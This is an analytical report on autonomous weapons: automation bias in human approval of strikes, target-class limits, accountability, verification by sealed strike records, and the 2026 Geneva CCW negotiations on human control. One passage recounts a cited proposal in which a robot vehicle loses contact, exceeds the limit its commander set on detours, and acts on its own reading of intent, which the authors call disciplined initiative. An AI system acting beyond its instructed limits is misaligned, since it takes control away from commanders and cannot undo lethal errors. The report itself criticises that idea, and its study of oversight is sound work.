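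The two groups stated nearly the same trust in AI (last row of the table), but the cadets gave in to wrong advice less than half as often. Stated trust did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice in this comparison, though it was associated with more switching in the larger survey. A questionnaire showing that officers are cautious about AI is therefore weak evidence of how many wrong strikes they would stop.

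Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion to algorithms is more common than automation bias. The 45% figure probably has the same flaw. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and 229 of these (89%) count as rejections. That is hard to believe unless most of these cadets had already given the right answer and kept it. Douer and Meyer's students provide better evidence of aversion, since they overruled a classifier that was more accurate than they were.

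### Approval, veto and choice before launch

A person can control a strike by approving it, by supervising the weapon with the power to veto the strike, or by choosing the target before launch. These methods lead to different outcomes if the person does nothing.

| Form of control | If the person does nothing | Time | Information | Working link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each strike | No strike | Enough to judge every match | A view of the target that does not depend on the machine's label | Until the approval arrives |
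| Supervising with a veto | The weapon strikes | Enough to notice a mistake, judge it and stop the weapon | The same, plus a warning when a sensor or data link has failed | Until impact |
| Choosing the target before launch | The weapon attacks the chosen target | As long as the target stays put, but none after launch | Facts that will still be true at impact | None |

Douer and Meyer's model, which treats approval and veto as equivalent, leaves out time. Suppose a weapon makes 100 wrong matches and 100 right ones, and the reviewer decides in time on only half of each. Among those, the reviewer stops 90% of the wrong strikes and lets all the right ones go ahead. If each strike needs approval, the weapon makes 5 wrong strikes and hits 50 real targets. If the reviewer has only a veto, the 100 matches that nobody judged in time also go ahead, so the weapon makes 55 wrong strikes and hits all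 100 real targets.

A crew facing a salvo of missiles may reasonably prefer a veto to an approval requirement, since an unanswered missile could sink the ship. For a drone searching a town for vehicles, missing a target usually matters much less, so requiring approval suits it better, provided it can keep its communications link. Jamming tends to break that link when it is most needed. A designer can make a weapon with a veto hold fire whenever the link fails, but an enemy can then stop it from firing by jamming the link.

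The Vincennes shows how a veto can also weaken control within a crew. Its captain used "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own authority unless the commander objects. General Crist noted that this made the captain rely even more on what they told him.

Choosing the target before launch gives people the most time to check it. Planners can compare several sources, consult a lawyer and ask who might be inside. This works well against a bridge or a parked radar, but poorly against a lorry that may have moved or be carrying other people by the time the weapon arrives.

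### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of the autonomy limit argue that a person can approve every strike without controlling any of them. Kahn and colleagues cite scholars who warn that AI advice could turn operators into "passive recipients of algorithmic output". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fits this description fairly well. The crew decided to fire, as the rules required, but their training and equipment gave them little reason or opportunity to decide otherwise.

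The problem may grow as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If one recommendation in 500 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 99.8% of the time and works faster than a careful reviewer. A commander who checks only how often reviewers are right can't tell the two apart.

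Orders can have the same effect. If procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, Kahn and colleagues point out, the error lies with the senior officers who wrote them, not with a biased operator. They argue similarly about Lavender, an Israeli system that drew up lists of suspected combatants in Gaza. According to early reports, people had only seconds to check each name. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had accepted. They rely on a single newspaper investigation. Even if they are right, critics still have reason for concern, because a longer check with a loose standard will let wrong strikes through.

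### Raising the catch rate

Supporters of human approval reply that it becomes a formality because of bad arrangements, which armed forces can change. The evidence for this is uneven.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training helps people avoid following wrong advice. The cadets followed wrong advice less often, even after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and only 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey, so those who took part may have been more careful to begin with.

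The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the source as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds, against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the source described as tested was no more accurate than the untested one, so the cadets were relying on an assurance that had no bearing on accuracy. Relying on such an assurance is sensible when it is true. The Patriot crews had received similar assurances about a system whose profile for identifying missiles also fitted a Tornado jet.

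Practice with failures may help more than general instruction. In laboratory studies, an automated aid's failure affected people's later behaviour more strongly than a run of good advice did. The British board's complaint that Patriot training had neglected false alarms is consistent with this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits.

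Training may not make up for a poor display. CSET's analysis of Airbus and Boeing, whose cockpits follow different philosophies of automation, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. The large screens aboard the Vincennes could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time, so the captain, who was using them to watch the small boats, relied on others to tell him the altitude. Crowe recommended looking into a display that marks an aircraft as ascending or descending, which would have made the false report of a descent much harder to believe.

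Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made users check a system's advice independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. For a weapon, that check might use a second sensor or require the operator to classify a picture before seeing the machine's label.

The Tornado inquiry supports giving operators more time, since the board thought that waiting would probably have changed the classification. The survey experiments support this only loosely, because their harder rounds changed both the time limit and the visibility of the aircraft. Operators also have to use the extra time on the right problem. The captain of the Vincennes held his fire while the airliner flew from 20 miles away to about ten, but he spent most of that time on the gunboats, and his crew became more certain of their mistaken identification.

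The case for requiring operators to justify each approval rests mostly on inference from the accidents, since neither survey experiment asked people to give reasons. If the Vincennes's air-defence adviser had been required to state the altitude shown on his own console before recommending fire, he would have had to read it. On the Gettysburg, a rule that somebody must confirm that IFF and the data network are working might have exposed the false belief that they were. But writing reasons can become a formality if the software offers a standard sentence to click on, and a crew with one minute would hardly have time to do it.

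Armed forces could test whether any of these measures work by planting wrong matches in exercises and counting how many the crew stops. To show with 95% confidence that a crew stops at least 98% of them, they would have to plant 149 and the crew would have to stop every one. That is far fewer than the thousands of non-targets needed to test a classifier, but the crew would probably need testing again whenever its members, displays or workload changed.

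## Objections from law, ethics and verification

A crew that stopped all 149 planted errors would reassure a commander, but a lawyer could still doubt that anyone can judge a strike hours before it happens, and a critic could still think that software should never pick out people to kill. Accident counts can't settle these disputes or show whether an army would keep a promise that outsiders can't check.

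### Targets that stay lawful

The ICRC's case for letting autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature depends on how long a target stays lawful:

1. People have to judge whether each strike is lawful, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to do so at activation.
2. The judgement holds only if the object is still a lawful target when the weapon strikes.
3. An object that is military by nature will probably still be one by then. An object that is military only through its use, purpose or location may not be.

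The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. It is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. If the vehicle is a bus and a commander activates a weapon at eight o'clock, as soldiers are boarding, the commander may be right to treat the bus as a target then but wrong by noon, when it is back on its usual route and the weapon's sensors would still detect the same bus.

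The ICRC cites the 1996 mine protocol to support the view that an attack starts at activation. The protocol applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays a mine. Treating the attack as starting later would make little difference, because the last person who could judge the strike would still be the one who activated the weapon.

The ICRC calls the contribution that objects of a military nature make to the fighting less variable, so it can still change. For example, destroying a tank that its crew has abandoned in a river may no longer offer any advantage.

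A tank parked beside a hospital is still a military objective, so a weapon limited to tanks could attack it. Whether the attack is lawful depends on proportionality, which can change when the tank moves a few streets. Suppose the tanks in an area spend a tenth of their time so close to civilians that an attack would be unlawful. A weapon that makes five unsupervised strikes there has a 41% chance of making at least one unlawful attack.

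The military advantage of a strike can vary too. According to the ICRC, a force that sends loitering munitions against radars as part of a larger attack on an air defence system may judge the advantage of each strike by what it adds to that attack. If the strikes are not part of a larger attack, the commander has to justify each one by the advantage of hitting its own target.

Suppose a tank's crew stop, open the hatch and climb out waving a white cloth. The law protects them once they have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, but their tank still has the heat and shape of a tank, so a weapon that identifies tanks by those features could attack it. Governments also disagree about what a white flag means. The ICRC lists Belgium and France among the states that regard it as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that regard it as a wish to negotiate.

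The ICRC raises surrender as an objection to weapons that target people, but the problem arises with any crewed target. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore require a person to approve each strike that software proposes on a crewed target. They would require this even on the high seas or in a desert without civilians, so that somebody can look for people who are wounded or have surrendered.

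A military radar may also guide airliners. The ICRC counts military radars as military by nature, and a munition that homes on the signal can't detect who else relies on the radar. If losing the radar would foreseeably endanger airliners, the commander must weigh that harm in the proportionality judgement. Planners can usually find out before launch whether a fixed radar has a civil role, and keep the munition away from it. By contrast, a civil airport radar that feeds data to an air defence battery is a military objective only through its use, so the ICRC's limit would exclude it as a target.

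The rule of precautions gives a separate reason to keep a person involved. The ICRC argues that the law may require a commander to use a weapon that lets someone intervene, or that leaves time to warn civilians, instead of an autonomous one if that is feasible. A force hunting parked lorries usually has such an alternative, though a crew under rocket fire may not.

The stability argument supports limiting the classes of target a weapon may attack, as a way of respecting the rule of distinction. Where civilians may be nearby or the target may have a crew, the rules on proportionality and surrender also support limiting the weapon's autonomy.

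### Weapons that target people

A person's status as a lawful target can change even faster than a bus's. In an ICRC example, a civilian stealing weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if the motive is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. No sensor can detect that motive. Sensors may also produce similar readings for a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it. The ICRC thinks an army could be denying quarter, the outlawed practice of leaving no survivors, if it sent a swarm against people and the software couldn't recognise the wounded or the surrendering.

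The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, proposes treaty wording for a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The wording reuses the mine treaty's phrase about the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and also covers any weapon whose target profile represents people. The ban would apply to weapons "designed or used" in this way, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by labelling a weapon "anti-vehicle". Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants such a ban too, and criticises the text under discussion in Geneva for leaving the issue out.

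An army might try to avoid mistakes by clearing an area and letting the weapon attack anyone who remains. In *Targeting people* (Article 36, 2019), Maya Brehm objects that this reverses the burden of proof. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but people who stayed behind would have to show the weapon that they were not targets. Brehm also warns of bias. Critics of "signature strikes", drone attacks on unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern, say that the patterns deny protection to civilian men of military age. Software could repeat that mistake wherever an army used it.

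A weapon that recognises people would need hardly any change before police could use it at a border or against a crowd, whereas a drone that recognises only tanks would be of little use to them. Brehm criticises a 2019 German army paper whose proposed ban covers only lethal systems meant for use against people. That ban would leave out weapons that apply "less-lethal" force, which police forces are most likely to buy.

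Tanks and ships contain people too, and a torpedo that sinks a frigate may kill more of them than a hundred drones that each target one soldier. Supporters of a ban reply with precedents. Governments have banned exploding bullets, blinding lasers and victim-activated mines for use against people while keeping similar weapons for use against equipment. This shows that states accept the distinction, but not that it is morally sound. A better reply is that anyone inside a tank is very probably a combatant, and can escape a weapon that targets tanks by getting out and moving away. A person on foot has no similar way to escape a weapon that targets people.

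That reply does not answer the argument from dignity. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls the targeting of people by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed", according to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* argues that handing the decision to a machine undermines the dignity of the soldiers it targets and of the civilians whom lawful attacks on military targets put at risk. On this view, the objection applies to attacks on a tank's crew as much as to attacks on an infantryman.

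Sceptics can point out that artillery crews who fire at a map reference don't consider their victims as individuals either. Brehm would answer that a person who plans an attack can still choose to spare a lawful target, while an army that programs the decision in advance gives up that choice. If she is right, dignity supports an autonomy limit on every strike that may kill someone, and a class limit that permits unsupervised attacks on crewed tanks is not enough.

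Some scholars expect machines to obey the law better than soldiers do. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagines a child walking into a building after a missile is launched at it. Software that noticed the child and aborted the strike would prevent a death that people have traditionally accepted as a terrible accident. Devitt thinks machines may eventually judge distinction and proportionality faster and more thoroughly than people. The chapter also gives a counterexample from the writer Paul Scharre. An Afghan girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, though a machine programmed to kill might lawfully have done so.

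Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2019 that researchers would have to solve many profound problems before software could match a conscientious soldier. That objection is a poor basis for a permanent ban, because software improves. A treaty advocate argues instead in Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* that people once made similar promises about chemical weapons and drones, and civilians still suffered.

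A lower error rate would also not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose that soldiers kill 5% of the people who try to surrender to them and software kills 1%. If soldiers meet 1,000 such people, they kill 50. If the software is so convenient that an army launches more attacks with it, and the software meets 10,000, it kills 100. The software would then reduce deaths only if the extra attacks replaced artillery fire or something else that would have killed more people.

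The missile Devitt describes doesn't need to choose its own targets. A person can select the building, and the software can be limited to calling off the strike, which is allowed both under a limit on what the weapon may attack and under a rule that keeps a human in the loop. The hope for better machine judgement is therefore a good reason to put such software into weapons that people aim. The evidence about surrender and mistaken status still favours a limit on target classes that excludes people.

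### Who answers for a wrong strike

After a wrong strike, the person who approved it, the commander who chose the target class and the engineers who built the target profile can each blame the others. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain why a court might convict none of them. A war crime generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and each person can argue that their role was limited and that nobody could fully predict what the machine would do. Many wrong strikes by people are not crimes either, as the Patriot cases show. This gap in responsibility matters when the same act by a soldier would have been a crime.

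The person who approved a strike is the easiest to identify but often the hardest to blame fairly. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide, and their screen showed a missile. Brehm considers it morally unfair to hold people legally responsible for a system that they can't properly understand or control. Gubrud and Altmann, members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want autonomous weapons banned, propose stricter rules in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A commander who can't distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment must hold fire, and an operator who lacks positive control over the weapon must refuse to use it. Neither may plead technical limits. Read strictly, these rules would stop anyone from approving a strike based on a processed radar track,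 except in the missile defences that Gubrud and Altmann would exempt.

The commander who activates an autonomous weapon has more time and more responsibility. The ICRC would consider it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it. It takes the same view if the commander doesn't know what else could trigger the weapon. A written target class helps an inquiry because investigators can establish what the target profile accepted and what was in the area. If the profile is a learned classifier, the commander and the investigators may both be unable to determine what it accepts.

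Whoever wrote the Patriot's "very broad" missile criteria may have contributed more to the Tornado's loss than the crew did. But the designers were preparing for missiles worldwide, not for the specific conditions in Kuwait that night, and it would be hard to prove that they were reckless. Legal reviews offer a partial remedy, because someone would have to sign off on each version of a weapon. States party to the First Additional Protocol must check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and the ICRC wants a fresh review whenever learning software changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets.

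The need to hold someone responsible for an attack is an argument for both limits, but only under certain conditions. Under an autonomy limit, the person in the loop can be held responsible only if they had the time and information to refuse. Under a class limit, the commander can be held responsible only if they could find out what the class includes.

### From control to command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose abandoning "meaningful human control" as the standard. They argue that an enemy can jam the link that supervision needs, that supervision wastes the machine's speed, and that demanding control over an autonomous system is close to a contradiction. They would instead apply mission command, which many Western armies use to direct their own soldiers. The commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate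 decides how to carry out the task. They also deny that autonomy creates an accountability gap, since a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment.

Hepworth and colleagues' worked example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the vehicle to report back, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the news arrives. They present this as disciplined initiative.

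The example is a poor guide to attacks because a commander can approve a detour afterwards and often correct a bad one. If an armed drone lost its link and made a strike outside its orders based on its interpretation of the commander's intent, the commander could not reverse any deaths afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues also concede that machines can't share in mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command. An army can't court-martial a vehicle for overstepping an order as it could a soldier, so the commander alone would have to answer for the vehicle's initiative.

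*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders sign "advance control directives" before launch, similar to the advance care directives that tell doctors what to do if a patient loses the capacity to decide. Commanders would prepare by watching the system in simulation, slowed down if it acts within milliseconds and sped up if it patrols an ocean for months. Devitt leaves the legal requirements to others and considers it an open question whether autonomous systems can behave predictably enough.

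An older criticism applies to both versions. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise human control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this, within limits, for targets that planners know and have mapped. They reject it for targets that a weapon finds after launch, especially among civilians, because the state still owes those civilians a duty of care but its agents can no longer influence what happens.

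Command before launch restricts a weapon in the same way as a target-class limit, and how much it protects depends on what the orders rule out. An order to attack radars in a stretch of desert for one hour restricts a weapon far more than an order to stop the enemy's advance. The argument for command before launch therefore supports narrow target classes and short missions, but such command cannot replace a limit on autonomy where the target may have changed by the time of the strike.

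### What an inspector can see

An inspector checks the two kinds of limit in very different ways, even before anyone fires.

| Where the limit sits | What an inspector can examine | What may stay hidden | How the owner could undo it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mine's fuse | The load that sets it off | How it will behave after years in the ground | Replace the fuse, mine by mine |
| A radar seeker's library | The signals it accepts, if the owner shows them | Entries that the owner withholds | Load another library |
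| A classifier's object list | The labels, and results on test images | What else the software accepts as a "tank" | Load new weights |
| An approval step | The console and the written procedure | A mode that skips the step | Change a setting |

An air force will be reluctant to show its radar library, because an enemy could work out from it which radars the library doesn't cover. The human approval step is the hardest to check. Gubrud and Altmann warned that making a remotely controlled weapon autonomous might take only a software switch. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that armies would regard software inspections as far too intrusive, and that they could load a different version soon after passing one. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mounts, but about 40 countries already have armed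 drones.

Some governments and lawyers think rules can work without inspection. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice and a fragile one. The ICRC argues that work on verification should not delay a treaty, and points out that the Biological Weapons Convention and the CCW's protocols on particular weapons were adopted without it. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which also lack compliance measures. But the temptation to cheat is much stronger with autonomous drones that still work when the enemy jams the link, because they are very useful, whereas few armies would gain much from blinding lasers.

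### Sealed records of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed to check human control after the fact. In Altmann's later version, the system works roughly like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The army keeps this record.
2. A program computes a hash from the record, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
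3. A "glass box" with a publicly known design stores the code and the time. The station also sends them to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, they ask for the records of certain strikes and compute the codes again. A mismatch reveals tampering.

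Armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible. Inspectors could check strikes at random or investigate suspicious ones. If 100 of 10,000 recorded strikes had no human approval, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The calculation assumes that every strike is in the register. An army could cheat by leaving the glass boxes off some of its drones, and inspectors would then need evidence from the battlefield. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or for more groups of drones than the available operators could have steered. Rebel groups would probably not take part.

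Munitions that destroy themselves are harder to cover, because the glass box holding their records is destroyed too. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before impact. Jamming can block that transmission, which would leave an army that complied with the same gap in its records as one that cheated. Altmann accepts that methods of cheating need systematic study, and sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle.

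A matching code also shows only that nobody changed the record, not that the operator thought about the strike. The recording could help, since it would show how long the operator looked at the picture and what else was on the screen. Investigators who found thousands of approvals at two seconds each would have good evidence that approval had become a formality.

Checking a class limit after a strike still requires knowing whether a person chose the target, because the limit applies only to autonomous weapons. Anyone can see that a wreck is a bus, but an army can answer that an operator chose it. The same problem arose with the Kargu-2 drone in Libya, where the victims' bodies could not show whether a person had selected them. According to Lawfare, a UN report of March 2021 alleged that the drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry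 agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could field the technology.

The ICRC's proposal is hard to verify for weapons that can switch modes, because it suggests that the restrictions need not apply when a force uses such a weapon in its non-autonomous mode. States could close this gap by applying the target limit in both modes, but an operator then could not use the weapon against a lawful target outside the limit, such as a requisitioned lorry. Target limits are therefore easier to verify than a requirement for human control when a weapon has no operator mode, as with mines. For weapons that can switch modes, outsiders would need the same sealed records to check either rule.

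## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and national rules

Limits on what a weapon may attack and requirements to keep a human in the loop bind an army only if its government accepts them, and governments have discussed both mainly in Geneva. In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked their chairperson to convene informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the meetings began the next year. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over. The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a text.

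The group's early agreements were general. In 2019 it agreed that the law requires people to make certain judgements in good faith, based on the information they have at the time. In 2023 it listed practical measures for the first time, including limits on the types of targets and on the duration and scope of an operation. The members then gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the parts of a possible agreement. They did not settle whether that agreement would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised between rounds of talks.

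### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

The limit on autonomy entered the talks as "meaningful human control", and each compromise weakened it slightly. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 1 September 2026, a Swedish delegate said that for years the discussions had shown broad support for meaningful human control, and then for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Sweden and many others already regarded as a compromise.

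The United States did not accept that wording either, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, which covers a 2025 session. American delegates called human control a new term that the law of war does not require. They also opposed combining control and judgement "in a single package", arguing that states would interpret a single standard differently. They wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and the measures that help armies meet them.

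The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), kept the package. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) It described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as needed for lawful use, and advised states to ensure it through measures such as these:

- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
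- making sure that users can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements";
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- making sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or deactivates itself;
- keeping it within a defined perimeter and restricting its use to "military objects".

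The December draft therefore treated a limit on targets as one way for people to exercise control. That matches the ICRC's old distinction between choices people make before a weapon operates and choices they make while it operates.

### The missing restriction to "military objects"

On 5 June 2026 the chair circulated a new version, which became the main part of the draft final report of 7 July. It dropped the restriction to military objects but kept the other four measures, and it still included "types of targets" among the things that states could limit.

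| Text | Wording on the human role | Types of targets | Number of engagements | "Military objects" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Listed | Listed | Included |
| June and July 2026 | "human judgement and control" | Listed | Listed | Removed |
| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Listed | Removed | Removed |

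The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for restoring a limit on autonomous weapons to military objectives *by nature*. It described the May 2025 and December 2025 drafts as having contained this limit, and Stop Killer Robots described the lost wording the same way. But the December draft contains only the phrase "military objects", which is not the usual legal term.

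The difference matters for a civilian bus that is carrying troops. If "military objects" means things that are military in themselves, the draft excluded the bus, as the ICRC wants. If it was a loose way of writing "military objectives", the draft allowed an attack on the bus and repeated a rule that already binds every attacker. The stricter reading fits the rest of the sentence better, because the stated aim was to minimise the likelihood of harm to civilians, and repeating an existing rule would do little to achieve that. Either way, the draft used "should", so the restriction was only a recommendation.

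The ICRC proposed a firmer sentence: "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." It also repeated its 2024 proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people, worded much like the 1997 mine treaty. It warned that without such additions the text would do little more than restate existing law, and that weapons built to attack people could spread to police forces, criminals and armed groups.

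Yet the ICRC did not make these additions a condition for going ahead. It called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) took the same position, saying that a ban on targeting people "can wait for negotiations". This was a reasonable tactic. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and reopening that text could have lost some of them. But it also left few people in the room defending a target-class limit. On the morning of 1 September, 23 governments commented on the paragraphs about the human role, but only Stop Killer Robots asked for the restriction to military objects.

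### Which weapons the rules would cover

Both limits depend on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The December draft had already settled that a weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. By September the negotiators were adding an exception for weapons whose users had chosen the "specific target or specific group of targets".

Norway's delegate explained how narrow that exception was. An operator who picks out one enemy vehicle by its number plate has chosen a specific target, and one who picks "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" has chosen a specific group. But an operator who tells a weapon to attack enemy vehicles in general has chosen only a category, so the weapon remains autonomous.

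On the last day, the chair confirmed that a weapon counts as autonomous if it determines for itself which objects to attack within "a category or class of targets", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. This would cover a Brimstone missile in its radar mode, but not a drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked on the video. Limiting a weapon to tanks would not exempt it from the rules, however reliably it recognised them.

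Brazil saw a gap in the exception. Suppose a planner programs a drone to destroy a particular lorry the next day. The target is specific, so the drone would fall outside the rules, even if the planner has no idea where the lorry will be or who will be in it. The chair therefore suggested that the user must also have determined "the moment of engagement". Several delegations objected to the wording:

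- Israel wanted to delete it, because a person who has chosen the target has already made the critical decision.
- Britain preferred "circumstances", since nobody can always fix the exact moment in advance. Norway, Canada, Denmark, Greece and South Africa supported this.
- Singapore replied that users can't determine circumstances either, because weather and enemies change, and suggested that they take "the anticipated circumstances" into account.
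- China argued that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War. Their users never know the moment of the explosion, so the phrase would turn many weapons that China considers non-autonomous into autonomous ones.

Brazil thought Singapore's wording would defeat the purpose. Some delegations had just confirmed that they wanted to exempt any weapon with a pre-selected target, whatever happened afterwards. China's objection has wider consequences, because a definition that left out weapons set off by their targets would leave out mines.

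### What "control" would require

The chair's August suggestions changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Delegates spent much of 1 September on this change in word order. "Human" could apply to both nouns in the old wording, but it applies only to "judgment" in the new one.

The American delegate welcomed the change because the group had never agreed on the term "human control". He said that armies have built automated controls into weapons for decades, and that these carry out human judgements about the law. On that view, a timer that shuts down a mine is a form of control, although no person operates it. Portugal worried that the new order would permit control "without a human in the loop". Egypt similarly objected that a weapon might pass because of its technical controls, with human judgement "reduced to an afterthought".

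To balance the reversal, the chair added a sentence saying that humans exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine, based on the attack's anticipated effects, that the weapon's use will comply with the law. Russia wanted to delete that condition, and its delegate asked who would later decide whether a forecast had been correct. This is a fair question about any rule that depends on foresight, but commanders already face it under the rule of proportionality.

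Ireland objected from the opposite side, fearing that one assessment before launch could stand in for human judgement indefinitely and would become less meaningful the longer the weapon operated. It offered to accept both the new word order and indirect control if people also kept the ability "to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system".

The Irish delegate said that states' existing practice already met this standard. The Harpy is probably an exception, because IAI advertises no way to call it back during its nine hours in the air. Germany liked most of the proposal but wanted to cut the words "throughout the operation of the system", which some might read as requiring constant oversight. Without them, a crew could argue that it had given effect to its judgement before launch, by choosing the area and the radar library, and did not have to supervise the weapon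 afterwards.

France and Czechia held a middle position. France said that control can take many forms, from direct operation to measures during development, and that commanders do not always need every measure. Czechia explained most clearly how a limit on target classes can serve as human control. Its delegate said that people exercise judgement when they define a weapon's purpose, its "permissible target profile", its geographical and time limits, and the conditions for switching it on and off. He insisted that people, never another machine, must make the legal assessment of when a weapon may attack a category of targets.

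Austria could not accept any wording that made a one-off authorisation sufficient. It also wanted the text to name "the presence of civilians" as a factor, and New Zealand and Brazil agreed.

These disputes stemmed from a disagreement about whether human control has any legal force. Türkiye argued that it does not. A customary rule needs consistent practice by states and their belief that the law requires it, and Türkiye thought neither was established yet. It supported human control as a policy. The United States also said human judgement and control had no customary status, and the Czech delegate called them means of complying with existing law rather than a new standard. Egypt had tried in March to reconcile the two positions by making judgement and control mandatory, but only as the means of obeying the law.

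### A cap on the number of strikes

The August suggestions also removed the reference to limiting how many strikes a weapon makes on its own. The chair said the group did not agree on whether the reference was needed, since the text already mentioned the scale of the operation.

| Position | Who | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cap | Ireland | It is one of the few concrete limits on how long one human judgement can last |
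| | Egypt | Outsiders can count strikes and verify the limit |
| | Portugal | The number bears on how serious a breach of the law is |
| Drop it | Türkiye | The number means little when many platforms fight together |
| | Czechia | A defence against many incoming threats may need many shots in a short time |
| | Italy | It might lead to the proliferation of systems |
| | Germany, South Korea | "Scale" already covers it |

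In the worked example with the broad profile, the weapon found 58.5 matches, 85% of them wrong. A cap of five strikes would cut its expected wrong strikes from 49.5 to about four. But it would cut the lawful targets struck from nine to fewer than one, so the ratio of wrong to lawful strikes would stay the same. The example also supports Italy's concern, since an army could send twelve weapons with five strikes each and attack every match.

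A cap still limits the damage from errors that nobody expects. If a software update makes a drone mistake ambulances for tanks, a cap of five strikes stops that drone after the fifth, and somebody may notice the error before the next drone takes off. This argument is weakest for guns that fire at incoming rockets, because the crew is present and the range of targets is narrow. The negotiators could have exempted such defences instead of dropping the cap for every weapon.

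### The report of 4 September

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September, having removed a paragraph on the manufacture and transfer of weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

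The draft also settled a dispute over which law the rules would rest on. The United States, Türkiye and Russia had resisted a reference to international law in general, while Chile, Portugal, Brazil and Mexico had wanted one, with Chile citing policing and security. The chair used a phrase from the CCW's preamble that limits the reference to the law that applies in armed conflict. This makes consensus easier but leaves out police and border forces, which are a concern for the ICRC.

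None of the changes the chair listed that day restored the restriction on military objects or added a ban on weapons that target people. The group then adopted its report late on 4 September. The report was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the adoption, but UNODA (2026) has since listed it among the meeting's documents.

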